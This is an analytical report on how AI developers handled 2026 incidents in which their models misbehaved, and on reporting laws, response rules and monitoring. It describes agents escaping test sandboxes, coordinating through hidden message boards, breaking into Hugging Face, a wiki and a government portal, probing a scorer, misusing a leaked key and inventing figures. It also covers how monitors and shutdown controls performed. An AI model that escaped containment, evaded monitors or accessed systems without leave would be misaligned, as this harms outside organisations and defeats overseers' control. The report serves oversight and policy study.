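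California's Act supports provisional reports less well. The developer has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the Act has no equivalent of the Code's "suspect with reasonable likelihood" standard, so a developer that only suspects a link to an injury could decide to wait before reporting. Still, a developer can amend its report later, the state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, and the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

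A company that can file a provisional report may still stay quiet if it worries more about attracting an investigation than about being wrong. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Provisional reports also don't help with events that the law doesn't cover, such as a theft of model weights in California before anyone gets hurt.

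A company can limit the damage by keeping the legal decision separate from the investigation. Its lawyers can check each incident against the reporting laws, as OpenAI says it does, without deciding which team investigates. The shared record should also show who at the company learned each fact and when. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, warns that under the Cyber Resilience Act a customer complaint or a news report can start the reporting period, and advises manufacturers to decide in advance what counts as becoming aware and who makes that assessment. At the cold store, the record would show that customer support heard about the technician at 16:30 on Monday, even if nobody told the lawyers until Wednesday.

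## What the 2026 incidents at AI developers show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to investigate break-ins by their own models at other organisations. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how AI developers handle events that concern both security and safety. The evidence has large gaps, because companies publish far more about what their models did than about which employees talked to each other. OpenAI's August technical report on the most serious case gives the exact minute of particular steps the agents took, but it doesn't identify the team that advised that a test could keep running after a security alert.

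### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to see how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the internet and away from the company's other systems. Agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and according to OpenAI, they were trying to solve the test.

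| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leave each other messages on the package server and use it to reach the internet. | An internal team at OpenAI notices some of this. |
| 27 June | Agents scan the research network. | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and find the messages, but on-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop. |
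| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the server unavailable. | Responders discover an administrator-level compromise, rebuild the server and tell its supplier about the flaw. |
| 7–9 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests, and agents reach the internet again. | OpenAI describes no alert at this stage. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion. |
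| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems. | A security tool alerts OpenAI. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence. | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. | The public |

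Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI overlooked several warnings or didn't act on them. The alert on 27 June was probably its best chance to act. The responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the package server to move around the network. But according to OpenAI, when the server failed a week later, the incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

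So the leaders lacked information that their responders had. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone also told its alignment researchers, so the report shows a failure to pass information up to leaders but doesn't establish one between the security and safety teams.

Events after the repair suggest that alignment researchers could have helped. Responders removed new jobs' access to the shared login and blocked the vulnerable parts of the server, which was a sensible way to fix the server. But OpenAI had trained one of the models while the first message board existed, and later found that during training this model had become more likely to probe its surroundings. Agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt server coming online. Later that day, they set up a new message board by a different method.

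An alignment researcher might have warned that the model would look for another way out, but that is speculation. A security responder could have prevented the break-in without this advice by keeping the tests off until somebody explained why the agents were writing to each other. The report doesn't identify who approved restarting the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers partly by luck. The alert on 19 July was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own incident, and that OpenAI's server appeared in its records. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence, and nine days had passed since the break-in began.

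### Who judged the harm

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. It also reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to do most of the work of finding out what this meant for its customers.

The Record reports that, at the time of its first notice, Hugging Face had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no tampering with public models or datasets. It was still checking whether the intrusion affected partners or customers. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, the company added findings about customer content on 27 July and later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and its description of the datasets. On 30 July,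 it also corrected its account of which outside parties were involved. A harm assessment that closed on 16 July would have missed these later findings and corrections.

Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis, The Record reports. The filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. A developer could reduce this problem by having its safety team approve access for known incident responders in advance.

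The agents also took over a container (an isolated software environment) that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal confirmed that neither its platform nor its isolation had been breached. This is useful to Modal's other customers, but it doesn't show what the affected customer lost.

OpenAI asked two outside groups to assess how the models behaved: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions. The agents' aim matters to someone retraining the model, but Hugging Face had to clean up the same servers either way.

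CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI also admits that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. OpenAI says the outside groups were assigned to study the models' behaviour, so the public account of how its staff handled the June alert comes mainly from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed in August

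By 18 August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run and was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The technical report, published on 26 August, includes a plan for incident response. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the behaviour of AI agents doesn't always fit neatly into either safety or security.

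The most concrete change is that OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. The alerts come from automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. The monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

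On 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff let the test continue although they knew that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false, even without proof that the agents had harmed anyone outside the company.

The company is also adding a procedure for misaligned models to its existing safety response plan. The procedure will specify which teams must take part, what triggers an escalation, and who can pause a model, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These are the right things to settle, but in August the company had still only promised to settle most of them. It also isn't clear how responders would switch from the separate cybersecurity plan to this procedure if the first sign was a network alert, as it was in June.

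### The monitoring replay

OpenAI later tested whether its new monitoring system would have caught the July escape. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes the system. Probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record before deciding whether to call a person.

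The company replayed the recorded activity with this monitoring switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to stop the test.

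OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail, so an unfamiliar attack might be harder to catch. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face, so the replay seems to count from a later escape, probably the one on the night of 9 July. The result doesn't show whether the monitors would have noticed the earlier access.

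A replay also can't test how people respond to an alert. On 27 June, a tool raised an alert and responders correctly identified the source, but the run continued. Faster alerts would have prevented the break-in only if someone had acted on them, so the 30-minute pause rule may matter more than the new monitors.

OpenAI also graded its own results in an earlier replay of misaligned actions by models that its employees were using. It found that new safeguards caught considerably more of the actions than before, and it rated all the misses as low severity. In one of them, a model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. The attempts failed, but a security analyst might not have rated them as low severity.

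### The German wiki

The wiki case began with the same kind of behaviour but did much less damage. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents started posting on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

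CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew about the activity and chose not to disclose it. The company later said it made that choice because the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

The first reason may be correct on a narrow definition. If a wiki lets anyone edit, an agent can fill it with messages without stealing a password or bypassing access controls. A security team looking for broken access controls could close the case, and so could a safety team looking for injured people. But someone's website would still have 17,000 posts that its users didn't write, and the agents would have found a way to communicate outside OpenAI's control.

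An effects-based test would have kept both teams involved, because the agents had altered another organisation's site and nobody could yet rule out further harm. OpenAI's second reason is weaker, because if models repeat a behaviour the company has already reported, the earlier fix may not have worked and staff have more to investigate. Agents were using shared infrastructure as a message board months before other agents did so on the way to Hugging Face. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the people investigating one case knew about the other.

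### The disclosure framework of 16 September

OpenAI promised to develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach, and published them eleven days later in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an incident can qualify for disclosure without causing harm. The lack of a break-in would therefore no longer be enough to exclude the wiki posts from the rules.

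Any employee can flag an incident and ask the company to make it public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. Investigators then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether the incident affected anyone outside OpenAI and whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

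| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may require telling third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed date |

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident on the third track, which has no deadline. That track therefore includes the cases most likely to have hurt outsiders. Allowing more time for a complicated investigation is reasonable, but a company can warn a victim long before it can publish a full report. The framework would work better with a separate, short deadline for that warning.

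The short deadlines would still be a big improvement. OpenAI published six cases with the framework, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered them. OpenAI found several on 25 May, 114 days before the public learned about them. In one of these, a model was looking up earnings figures for a California county. It used someone's exposed access key without permission, then made the figures up when it still couldn't find them.

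That case could interest both teams, because the security team would want to warn the key's owner and the safety team would look for anyone who had relied on the figures. According to press accounts of the framework, safety and alignment staff make the decisions. The accounts don't mention a role for security, though security staff can flag cases like any other employee and may also take part in investigations in practice.

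ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that each account OpenAI publishes will include any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour. This should help outsiders compare cases. The accounts would be more useful for judging coordination if OpenAI also included when it told each affected party and whether the security and safety teams were both involved by then.

### The Australian Medicare portal

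On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that OpenAI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that delivers health and social payments. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the agents accessed both public and non-public files, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency.

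The 84 days must have started by 2 July, more than a week before agents broke into Hugging Face. It isn't clear how much of that time OpenAI was unaware of the breach and how much it spent deciding what to do. Better monitoring might have helped if nobody noticed until September, but if a security analyst knew in July, the company needed a rule requiring someone to notify officials in Canberra.

OpenAI couldn't assess the harm properly without Services Australia. A table of national totals could be harmless, but one covering a few patients in a small town might identify them. The agency needed to know early so it could check the files, change passwords and search its own logs before any expired.

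In remarks in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been slower to make disclosures than it would have liked, and explained that it had to understand enormous activity logs and work with the organisations affected. The logs are a good reason to delay a full account, but not to delay a first message to the agency once OpenAI knew that its agents had been inside the portal.

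The day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's sites. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't consider any of these actions breaches. OpenAI may be right, but a website's owner can better judge what the site allows and whether anything changed. If the developer decides alone, the owner may never get the chance to disagree.

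OpenAI disclosed another case on the same day, in which 53 images supplied by ChatGPT users ended up on image-hosting sites. According to Tom's Hardware, the users hadn't opted out of letting the company train models on their data. The security team could look for every copy and ask the sites to remove it. Someone also had to look at the images to decide what to tell each user, since a photo of a passport calls for a very different message than a photo of a sunset.

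### Anthropic's review

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The cases dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, a malicious software package from a model ran on 15 systems.

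Anthropic found these cases by searching old records for a problem it had just seen at a competitor. The reviewers knew what to look for, which is a good argument for sharing incident reports between companies. However, some of the intrusions had gone unreported for about three months, which raises doubts about detection at the time.

Anthropic changed both its procedures and its technology. In its 31 August post, the company reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also decided to work on the models' behaviour as well as the test environments. This fits the evidence better than treating the cases as configuration mistakes, because a model that stopped when it reached a stranger's computer would have done far less damage. Anthropic's public account doesn't make clear who contacted the three organisations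 or who assessed the damage on the 15 systems.

### The September DNS incident

An incident on 20 September tested OpenAI's new response rules. A research model in training got around the network restrictions through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. Detection worked well, with the monitoring system raising an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledging it three minutes later.

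Tom's Hardware reports that the automatic shutdown failed and training continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for deciding whether to pause. It is unclear from the published accounts whether staff promptly ordered a stop but couldn't carry it out, or kept investigating while the model ran. Business Today presents the continued run as an advantage because the team could investigate while training was still underway.

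Either explanation points to a problem that sharing information can't solve. Even if the security and safety teams agree within a minute that a model has to stop, they still need a working way to stop it.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In November, the company introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The model needs permission from Control Room for each request, and if Control Room fails, every request is denied (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

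This should prevent a broken switch from leaving a model running. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction, so they don't include the time people spend deciding. If a responder takes 40 minutes to reach an alignment researcher, the model can keep working for 40 minutes and 35 seconds.

OpenAI also wants permission to train to depend on how staff handled earlier incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful results. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. If reviewers apply the guidelines strictly, an unexplained message board could stop the next training run as well as the current test.

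OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company combines alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. IT之家 reports that the company no longer considers a sandbox enough by itself to contain a capable model. When employees start using a new model, it may get access to the internet, Slack messages and code, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. A security team that grants this access needs to know how the model behaved in alignment tests, and the alignment team needs to know what the model will be able to access.

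### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Her unnamed sources counted failed and successful attempts to get around restrictions, in tests and in the real world. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused real-world harm, though the investigations were still under way.

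The number is large partly because companies run many tests. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, so the 1.5% rate doesn't show how often the model would try in ordinary use.

Even a quick check of every incident would take a lot of staff time. In a hypothetical case with 30,000 incidents and 20 minutes for each, the first check would take 10,000 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for 25 people. Having both teams check every incident would double that. At anything near this scale, a company has to sort the incidents before it calls in both teams.

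A company could first check whether a model reached, changed or copied anything outside its test environment. Automated tools could group blocked attempts by method and send a sample to alignment researchers. The company would tell the security and safety teams immediately about any contact with an outside system. It would also send them any report from an outsider immediately, because its own records may be wrong about where the model went. In June, OpenAI's responders linked the alert to activity inside the research network, although agents had found a way to the internet a month earlier.

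A failed attempt can also be an early warning. A model that is blocked 500 times may find a way through the next week, so someone should review blocked attempts for new methods and sudden increases. Otherwise, a company could close thousands of harmless cases and still miss the pattern that led to the Hugging Face incident.

The published accounts of these incidents describe damage to computer systems, private data and other people's websites, but no deaths, physical injuries or environmental harm. The incidents therefore provide no direct evidence of how a security team would work with a doctor or an ecologist. They show, however, that a developer may need a victim's help even when the harm is only to data.

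### What outsiders can check

Outside assessors may provide better evidence about the security and safety teams. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's work includes assessing OpenAI's monitoring.

The assessors may not have access to the conversations that matter most for coordination. Sydney Von Arx, founder of Nightingale and one of the researchers who exposed the wiki case, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and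 that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

An assessor can use logs to find out when a monitor raised an alert, but would probably need to interview the people on call and read their messages to find out why staff let the June test continue. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal some of this, because a court may be able to make the company hand over the messages from 27 June. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents are signs of a "loss of control" and of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.
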